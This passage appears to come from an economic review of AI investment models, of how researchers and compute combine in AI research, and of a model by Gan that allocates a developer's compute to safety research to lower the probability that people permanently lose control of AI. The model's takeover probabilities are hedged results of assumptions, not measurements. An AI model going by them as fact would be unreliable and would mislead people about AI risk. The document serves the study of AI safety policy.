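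The factor of 2.7 also depends on forecasts. About three quarters of the 2,452 billion dollars is spending that firms forecast for 2026 or that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027. Stopping the same calculation at the end of 2026 gives a factor of about 2. The factor depends even more on the 2022 starting stock, which includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If half of that stock were unrelated to AI and stayed constant afterwards, the factor would be about 4.4.

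The required return cancels out of the calculation only if it hasn't changed. If investors had become keener on AI and now accepted a return of 10 percent instead of 15, firms would want about 22 percent more capital without any gain in productivity. The factor would then be 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make their estimate too low.

The model fits the timing of the investment poorly. If firms had learned of a single boom before 2024 and could adjust at once, they would have invested about 1,200 billion dollars in 2024 and about 417 billion in each of the next three years. They actually invested 226 billion in 2024, and projected investment rises to 1,090 billion in 2027. The usual kind of adjustment cost would spread the response out, but investment would still start high and decline, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The rising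 path looks more like a response to repeated good news, to shortages of chips and power, or to booms that firms expect later. If firms are already building for later booms, the boom that has happened is smaller than 2.7.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the firms' beliefs are correct. They may all be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Even if every firm is realistic about the technology, competition could distort the result, because the firms may be building for market shares that they can't all have. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each firm still appears to expect a large gain. But a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers would build more data centres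 even if AI became no more productive, and the formula would count that expansion as a productivity gain. Market power could have the opposite effect, since a firm that limits investment to protect its prices would appear to expect less from AI than it does.

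## Researchers and compute as joint inputs

Wachter and Wachter treat everything a technology firm builds as a single kind of capital. A frontier developer also needs people to decide what to run on its chips, and the chips are worth more to it when it has enough good researchers. A model with both inputs needs a formula for how they combine, and that formula affects how many people the developer should hire.

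### How staff and chips combine

Economists often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

R = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research input, the combined effort that goes into finding better algorithms. E is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, both scaled to equal 1 at the start. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to staff, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Doubling both E and L doubles R for any value of σ. Algorithmic efficiency, A, follows the same ideas equation as before, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ.

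When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = E^γ × L^(1−γ)

Suppose the weights are equal and the developer hires ten times as many researchers without buying any more compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input with ten times the researchers | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Research input with unlimited researchers | 2 | No limit | No limit |

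At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers and compute are complements. Most of the new staff have little compute for their experiments, so research input less than doubles. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and a large enough staff can make up for any shortage of compute. At 2, a developer that lost all its experiment compute would keep a quarter of its research input, which seems optimistic for a field that relies so much on trial and error.

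If the developer instead doubles its compute, one more researcher adds 78 percent more research than before at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 percent more at 1 and 21 percent more at 2. Extra chips make hiring more worthwhile in all three cases. A forecaster who raises projected compute but not projected hiring is therefore assuming that the developer ignores this effect or can't find enough people to hire.

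### The cheapest mix

Suppose the developer wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. A researcher costs w and a unit of compute costs r. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research as the last dollar spent on chips, since otherwise the developer could move a dollar and get more. With the CES function, this condition becomes

E/L = (γ/(1−γ) × w/r)^σ

When the price of compute halves, w/r doubles, so compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ. The ratio of staff spending to compute spending changes by a factor of 2^(1−σ).

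| Effect of halving the price of compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per researcher | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Staff cost relative to compute cost | 1.4 times | Unchanged | Halved |
| Number of researchers on the same total budget | Up 17 percent | Unchanged | Down 33 percent |

The last row assumes that the two bills were equal at first. Cheaper compute can lead the same developer to hire or to cut staff, depending on a number that is hard to measure. If the developer also raises its research budget because research has become cheaper, it will employ more people than the row shows.

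Modellers can use the same reasoning to set the weights on researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which combined research input rises when that input grows by one percent. If the developer doesn't minimise its costs, modellers can infer from the shares only what it believes about each input.

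*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending in National Science Foundation data. Labour's share is much lower at AI developers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending, and they use 67 percent. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, since compute made up more than half of its research costs in the first half of 2026 even if every employee is counted as a researcher.

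The staffing appendix in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites Ho and Whitfill for a weight of 0.67 but applies it to researchers instead of compute. Reversing the weights changes the appendix's result only slightly. If compute growth halves and hiring continues as before, time horizon growth falls by 47 or 48 percent instead of about 45 percent.

### Estimates of the elasticity

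Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Taking logarithms of the cheapest-mix equation makes σ the slope of the line relating compute per researcher to the price of researchers relative to compute.

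The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and developers increased compute per employee so much that staff's share of research spending fell. Developers would behave this way if compute could readily replace people.

Whitfill and Wu then try a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. They replace E with

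N = x × (research compute / training compute)

where N is the number of near-frontier experiments the developer can run, and x allows for learning from smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Staff's share of spending nevertheless fell. Developers would then seem to have kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because people couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

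| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But when compute prices are calculated differently, the raw-compute estimate falls slightly below 1, where compute and staff are complements. That estimate is only about one standard error from 1, so the Cobb-Douglas function would fit that version well.

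The data on research compute are even weaker. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute that year, nine times the compute used in final training runs. Using the wrong ratio can distort both estimates, but only if the true ratio changes.

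This assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". They also argue that if the raw-compute version is right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result, but the result changes a lot. This test is weaker than it seems because they calculate research compute from training compute. Any error in the training figures therefore enters both sides of the regression, which could by itself push the estimate of σ towards zero.

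The choice of version matters greatly when a developer's AI can do all the cognitive work of research but its compute stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, it accelerates only when (1−γ) × λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, compute caps research input, and progress can't keep accelerating as long as new ideas get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI's spending and staff imply a λ/β of about 0.95, while their central estimate from counts of published language-model papers is 1.89. Under the Cobb-Douglas function with a compute weight of two thirds, (1−γ) × λ/β is a third of each value, which is well below 1 in both cases.

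Before these estimates appeared, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which with equal weights on the two inputs limits AI software progress to five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a developer has. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) doubts that such figures apply. In manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. AI researchers can also test an idea on a much smaller model, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times the present speed implausible and favours an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. It bases this range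 on judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could defend a lower ceiling.

Forethought also argues against an elasticity near zero in the near-frontier version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. If those experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no such slowdown. Better algorithms also let a developer run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips, so the number of useful experiments can grow even when compute is fixed.

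Later work hasn't settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They propose giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. Ho and Whitfill propose the same for compute budgets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers may not help much, because different elasticities imply similar gains. With equal weights, doubling staff alone raises research input 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the staff would separate the cases better, but managers who have never tried this would be guessing.

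### AI workers as a use of compute

Research labour no longer has to come from people. In one of the models that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines, it all comes from AI:

L = C × A

C is the compute devoted to AI research and A is how efficiently AI uses it. A developer that doubles either one has twice as many workers. Putting this into the ideas equation gives

dA/dt ∝ C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

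so with constant compute, progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. Ord notes that the formula leaves out human labour. It also has no separate experiments, so the developer never has to choose between running more workers and giving the existing ones more to work with.

Whitfill and Wu let a developer choose how to split its compute between AI researchers and experiments. In their equation, labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, each of which uses a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a developer takes half the chips from its experiments to run nine AI researchers for every human, each as good as a human. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, research input rises 3.7-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, and 2.2-fold if it is 1. At 0.5, research input falls by 5 percent, because halving experiment compute reduces it more than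 the tenfold increase in labour raises it.

If AI does all the research, the developer can choose the best division of a fixed amount of compute. With equal weights, the rule is

compute for AI workers / compute for experiments = A^(σ−1)

Suppose a developer splits its research compute evenly between AI workers and experiments, and the AI workers then become ten times as efficient. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 2, the developer should give AI workers 91 percent of the compute. At an elasticity of 1, it should keep the even split. At 0.5, it should cut their share to 24 percent, because it already has plenty of labour and is held back by too few experiments. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs by a factor of ten, the even split remains best at every elasticity.

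OpenAI reported that coding AI's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months. This might therefore suggest a high elasticity, but it could equally mean that AI had become able to do new tasks, which would increase its share of compute at any elasticity.

Adding AI and human workers together also implies that enough weak AI researchers can replace any human. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. If AI can do a share α of them, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity to at most

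L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 for σ from *GATE*. The limit is then about 6 times the research the humans could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. It is proportional to the number of people, so hiring still matters when AI labour is abundant, provided that some tasks remain beyond AI.

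Compute in this model only runs AI workers. Tadepalli leaves the choice between running AI workers, experiments and training to future research. Leaving out experiment compute affects the results, because Tadepalli measures past growth in research input by growth in staff. On that measure, the return is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 at which AI becomes efficient quickly enough to sustain an acceleration. Counting experiment compute with Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates would lower the return to about 0.8.

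A similar bottleneck can arise within one researcher's job. In a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses the Cobb-Douglas and CES functions to combine code with everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a researcher who produces eight times as much code gets less than twice as much done. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in code would multiply output by about 2.8.

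### Hiring as a decision

Most of the models take human headcount as given. The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model use a preset path for labour. Tadepalli fixes the number of researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour constant when they test whether progress would accelerate. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, once AI has automated research, research labour rises in proportion to the quality of AI software, so human hiring no longer matters. Whitfill and Wu do assume in their estimates that developers choose how many staff to hire, but at a wage the developers can't influence.

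The accuracy of a fixed staffing path depends on the headcount data behind it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year, while Ho and Whitfill use a rate equivalent to 2.3-fold for the same company after the release of ChatGPT. Over three years, the first rate multiplies staff by about 4 and the second by about 13.

Headcount would respond to compute if it were derived from the cheapest-mix equation, but that equation assumes a developer can hire as many people as it likes at the going rate. Good AI researchers are scarce. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 of them at 1 million dollars each and must raise everyone's pay by 0.05 percent to attract one more. The new researcher then costs about 1.5 million dollars, of which 0.5 million is raises for existing staff. If the developer uses that figure for w and the elasticity is 1, the cheapest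 mix has 50 percent more compute per researcher than it would with w at 1 million dollars.

Competition for staff can also raise spending without adding research. If two developers bid for the same hundred people, pay goes up but the number of researchers stays the same. A modeller who uses spending to measure research effort has to adjust for these price changes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index does this for AI research, where compute prices fall quickly but wages don't.

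Pay also complicates the estimates of σ. Something that makes researchers better at using compute could raise both their pay and the amount of compute per person, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this by using only the differences in developers' pay explained by local wages for skilled workers. The estimates become 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments, so the two versions still give conflicting results.

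Researchers take time to recruit and to become productive. If a developer's compute doubles before it has hired anyone, research input rises by only a third at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 41 percent at an elasticity of 1. It doubles only once staff have doubled too. A developer that orders chips 12 to 18 months ahead must guess how many researchers it will be able to recruit by the time the chips arrive. Forethought notes that estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because organisations gradually find better ways to use whatever they have most of. It suggests that fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks.

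Headcount also doesn't measure researchers' quality. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a developer were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With the same compute, equal weights and an elasticity of 1, a developer would need 36 times as many ordinary researchers to get six times the research input, and with an elasticity of 0.5, no number would be enough. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a developer gains more from recruiting a few exceptional people than a model based on headcount can show.

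Developers must also decide which research tasks to give to AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people and research that a developer has actually handed over. They leave the decision to automate, and the choice of tasks, to future work. A model of that decision would compare a researcher's pay with the cost of running AI for the same task, including the value of the experiments that the same chips could have run. A developer short of compute might then keep people on work that AI could do.

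### Staff for safety research

The headcount data that Whitfill and Wu use don't separate researchers from operations staff, or capability researchers from safety researchers. Modellers can still use the cheapest-mix equation to see why a share of compute may be a poor guide to a share of staff. If capability research has a compute weight of two thirds, safety research has a weight of one third, and both have an elasticity of 1, then capability research uses four times as much compute per person as safety research. A developer that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, as Anthropic did in its sample week, would then have about 20 percent of its researchers working on safety.

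The weight for safety is only illustrative, but Anthropic's figures slightly support the view that safety research relies more on labour. In the same week, safety research used 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, twice its share of all research compute. Safety teams may therefore need more AI workers per experiment.

The effect of moving researchers between capability and safety work also depends on compute. If a developer doubles its safety staff but leaves the compute for safety research unchanged, safety research rises by a third, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between researchers and compute and equal weights on the two. The remaining capability researchers have more compute each, which partly offsets the loss of their colleagues. A promise to hire more safety researchers can therefore increase safety research by much less than it increases headcount if the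 developer doesn't also give them more chips.

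## Safety research within one developer's compute budget

A developer that gives its safety researchers more chips has to take them from capability research or from customers. Gan asks which of the two should lose compute, and when, if the developer's total compute is fixed. In the optimisation model, a regulator, rather than the developer, divides the compute to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The regulator may reduce service to customers only by a certain amount and may not delay any milestone by more than 12 months.

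Gan alone wrote this paper and a companion paper on risk ceilings, both from November 2026. Neither appears to have been peer reviewed yet.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The developer gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, and the shares add up to 1. Capability grows at the rate

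dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better AI does research faster. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × (s/0.05)^0.5)

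When safety research gets its starting share of 5 percent of compute, safety knowledge grows by σ a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns something by studying the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety research all the compute speeds it up 2.7-fold.

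In this equation, learning depends on safety's share of compute. Total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a constant 5 percent share amounts to eight times as many chips by the end, but it doesn't produce knowledge any faster.

The third equation gives the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

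The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how much capability the developer gains, however long that takes. Slower development therefore increases the total danger from models in use but doesn't change the total danger from training. Each increase of 0.69 in knowledge, S, halves both dangers.

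H is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main version of the model, the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calibrates using a worked example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. The strict safety regime in the example would keep the country ahead of China. If there were three frontier companies, the regime's 40 percent risk would average roughly 1 percent a month from each. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures only as an example.

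| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Probability under a strict safety regime | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Longest delay to any milestone | 12 months | AI Futures Project, as the time a rival needs to catch up |
| Starting shares for research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Assumed |
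| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Exponents in the capability and knowledge equations | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Danger from models in use, as a share of the total | Half | Assumed |
| Danger in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumed |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5 percent | Chosen by Gan |
| Productivity of safety research, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40 percent |
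| Levels of φ, h and k | | Fitted to the 18 months and 75 percent |

The table contains no measurement of danger. The catastrophe probabilities that follow are consequences of the worked example and Gan's assumptions.

### Two changes to the starting split

The capability equation explains why halving capability research's share, from 50 to 25 percent, delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The pace of research at any given date and capability falls to 71 percent of what it would have been. Because compute quadruples each year, research capacity, its square root, doubles. The capacity that the developer has accumulated by month t is therefore proportional to

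2^(t/12) − 1

At full speed the expression reaches 1.83 in month 18. The same capability takes the same accumulated capacity at any speed, so for the slower developer the expression must reach 1.83/0.71, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1. Halving the compute for research lengthens the period by only 23 percent, because the extra months come when chips are most plentiful.

If the developer leaves capability research unchanged and raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers, the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. That is a 22 percent cut in their compute. Gan assumes that the value of their services rises with the square root of compute, so that value falls by 11.5 percent.

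Safety knowledge then grows 36 percent faster. By month 18 it reaches 2.11 instead of 1.55, so the hazard that month is 43 percent lower. Over the whole period, cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.86, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The regulator can do better at the same cost to customers by shifting safety effort earlier. Giving safety 25.8 percent of compute for about the first twelve months and 5 percent afterwards lowers the probability to 52.1 percent. The best twelve-stage plan lowers it to 51 percent by starting safety at more than a third of compute and returning it to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range, around month 15.

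Safety research done early protects nearly everything that follows, and when development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Early research also takes less value from customers. Because compute and model quality both rise, a given share of compute is worth about 8.5 times as much to customers at the end of the period as at the start.

Part of the case for early spending depends on the knowledge equation. If learning rose with the square root of total compute as well as with safety's share, safety teams would benefit from waiting for more chips, just as customers do. Compute growth would then no longer favour early spending, but the other advantages would remain.

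### When customers should give up compute, and when research should

Gan compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Slower research also counts as lost service, because it delays the better models customers would have used.

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. Safety gets the same amount of compute as it would if the point came from customers, and each dangerous level of capability also arrives later, when more knowledge is available. The developer spends longer at each level, which adds hazard, but in the main case the extra knowledge reduces hazard by more. Taking the point from research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers.

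The loss from a delay depends on what happens to the chips used for capability research when the period ends and that research no longer needs them. If they can serve customers immediately, customers' share jumps to 95 percent, so any delay postpones a large improvement in service. If they are unsuitable for that, the loss is much smaller. The next table sets the figures for taking one percentage point from customers to 1, starting from the split in which safety has 14.8 percent.

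| Source of one more point for safety | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research, if customers later get 95 percent of compute | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Research, if customers stay at 45 percent | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The developer should take the compute from customers in the first of these futures, and at least partly from research in the second. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent.

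The result also depends on research's initial share of compute. Taking one percentage point from a large share is a small proportional cut, so it causes little delay. If research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it should give some up even when customers could use every chip it releases. If research starts with less than 42 percent, the compute should come from customers' share even when customers could never use more.

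Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research because at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, but the accounts don't quite establish this. Excluding free users and safety research lowers the share to about 62 percent, just under the threshold, and some of that 62 percent is internal use that may not be research. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below the threshold.

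Whether to take compute from research or from customers also depends on how quickly extra service loses value. Under the square-root assumption, doubling service adds 41 percent to its value. If doubling it added only 19 percent, the compute should come from research in both futures, because customers' remaining compute would be highly valuable and the expansion at the end would be worth less. If it added 68 percent, the compute should come from customers in both. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to price suggest that the value of extra service falls very rapidly, which favours taking compute from research. Customers may respond more to price over longer periods, which would weaken that conclusion.

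The choice of source makes little difference to the risk at the 11.5 percent limit, but it matters more when the regulator lets customers lose more. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the best twelve-stage plans that Gan found.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers give up compute | Research may too, and customers can use its chips later | Research may too, but customers can't use its chips later |
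|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 51.0 | 51.0 | 50.1 |
| 34.5 percent | 36.0 | 33.9 | 28.2 |
| 69.1 percent | 30.0 | 21.1 | 14.5 |

Each further chip taken from customers for safety research hurts them more than the last, so taking chips from capability research eventually does less harm. The developer should then move most of capability research's compute to safety early, because an early cut delays every later level of capability, and models are not yet very dangerous during the delay.

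### A regulator's choice

The developer in this model has no aim of its own. It earns no profit, has no competitors and divides its compute as the regulator orders. The results therefore don't predict how Anthropic or OpenAI will divide theirs.

A real developer would have reasons to resist a cut to the share of its compute used for research. Anthropic, for example, seems to give up immediate revenue to keep compute in research. If a regulator cut that share from 50 to 40 percent, the company could restore its research compute by buying 25 percent more chips. The model excludes this response because it holds total compute fixed. It represents competitors through the 12-month limit on delay, and Gan models their behaviour in a separate paper.

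The regulator must also be able to tell what the chips are used for. Anthropic reports that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of the share used for safety relied on rough labels. Separating safety research from capability research is harder still, because much research contributes to both.

The AI Futures Project proposes a way round this difficulty. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, with some exceptions. A developer that used the safety share for capability research would pay for the chips and share the findings with its competitors. But developers would keep their best methods out of published experiments, which could make the safety work less relevant. The group suggests starting with a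 safety minimum of around 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research, and raising it once the arrangement works.

These minimums would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under Gan's capability equation, the takeoff period would then end in month 33, a delay of 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That would raise the effective share to 10 percent, and the period would end in month 28, within the limit on delay.

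### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and a company could continue only while its risk stayed below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay without knowing how productive safety research is.

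The example ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of having the final model in use would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so S must reach at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57. That takes 17.2 months if the developer uses every chip for safety research and σ is at its fitted value. The developer has 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months in total. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times its fitted value, 30 months is too short and the developer cannot keep both promises.

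Gan also constructs a plan that works at slightly higher productivity. The developer puts all its compute into safety for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so an eighth of it then gives capability research as many chips as half did at the start. The developer then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late and uses the remaining chips for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Gan leaves open whether any plan can keep them between 0.57 and 0.69.

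At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, far less than 51 percent. But customers get no services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five years' services, about 35 times as much as under the 11.5 percent limit. Gan measures that limit against the takeoff period alone. A regulator who knew that productivity was at least the fitted value could instead order a plan with only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, and the risk would still be 8 percent.

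When a regulator fixes the compute shares, the dates are known in advance but the risk depends on how well safety research works, whereas a risk ceiling keeps the risk below a limit but makes the dates depend on the research. If the productivity of safety research were half the fitted value, a developer that slowed down just enough to respect the example ceiling would be 25 months late, and at a quarter of the fitted value it would be 52 months late. A rival that needs a year to catch up would have overtaken it long before then.

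### How much safety is worth paying for

Gan sets the loss that customers may bear instead of deriving it from the value of avoiding a catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from that value. American policymakers value saving a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Jones concludes that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

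The 5 percent figure spreads roughly one year's GDP over twenty years, and it is what society should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk. Removing half the risk would justify half as much spending. The figure depends just as much on the value placed on a life. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 0.7 percent a year for twenty years. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

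Even the lower estimates are much larger than the sums in Gan's main example. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent would shift about 3.8 billion dollars a year to safety research, whereas Jones's 1 percent of American GDP is roughly 300 billion. Lost revenue is a fairer measure of the cost. At nearly 7 dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers, Anthropic would lose about 27 billion dollars a year, still less than a tenth of Jones's figure.

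The comparison covers one developer at its present size, and losing control of AI isn't the same as everyone dying. Still, it suggests that if safety research works about as well as Gan assumes, society should accept a much larger loss of service than 11.5 percent. At those levels, some compute should also come from capability research. But the amount worth spending depends on how much it achieves, which is the least certain number in both approaches.

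### The return to safety research

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Dario Amodei believes that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, but he doesn't give a number that a modeller could use.

The fitted value of σ therefore depends on Gan interpreting the strict safety regime as a 12-month pause. If the pause alone explains the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a year of research at the usual 5 percent share must remove 64 percent of all later hazard.

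Besides a year of research, the regime that the AI Futures Project describes would have companies use safer but more expensive AI designs, monitor their models while they run, and appoint someone with the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves. Some of the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent would come from these restrictions, so crediting all of it to research probably overstates how productive research is. If the pause alone reduced the risk only to 50 percent, σ would fall from 0.086 to 0.060 a month, and the best early plan that takes its compute from serving customers would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51 percent.

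Gan also varies the starting probability of AI takeover. The forecasting group Samotsvety has put the probability of takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. The best early plan reduces the risk from 25 percent to 13.8 percent, or from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by the same proportion in both cases because Gan assumes that the pause would be equally effective. These results therefore show what happens if AI is less dangerous, but they don't test whether safety research works.

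A better test is to keep the models equally dangerous and change only the research. The following results assume a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, with the compute taken from customers.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted productivity | 75.0 percent | 58.1 percent |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1 | 30.7 |
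| Half as productive | 93.5 | 88.4 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Learning also rises with total compute | 59.2 | 35.2 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0 | 58.7 |

The risk at full speed also depends on how productive safety research is, because the starting 5 percent share already goes to that research. With research a quarter as productive as the fitted value, nearly tripling the safety share reduces the probability of catastrophe by barely one percentage point. This is partly because a catastrophe is already almost certain in that case, but cumulative hazard also falls by only 11 percent, compared with 37 percent at the fitted productivity.

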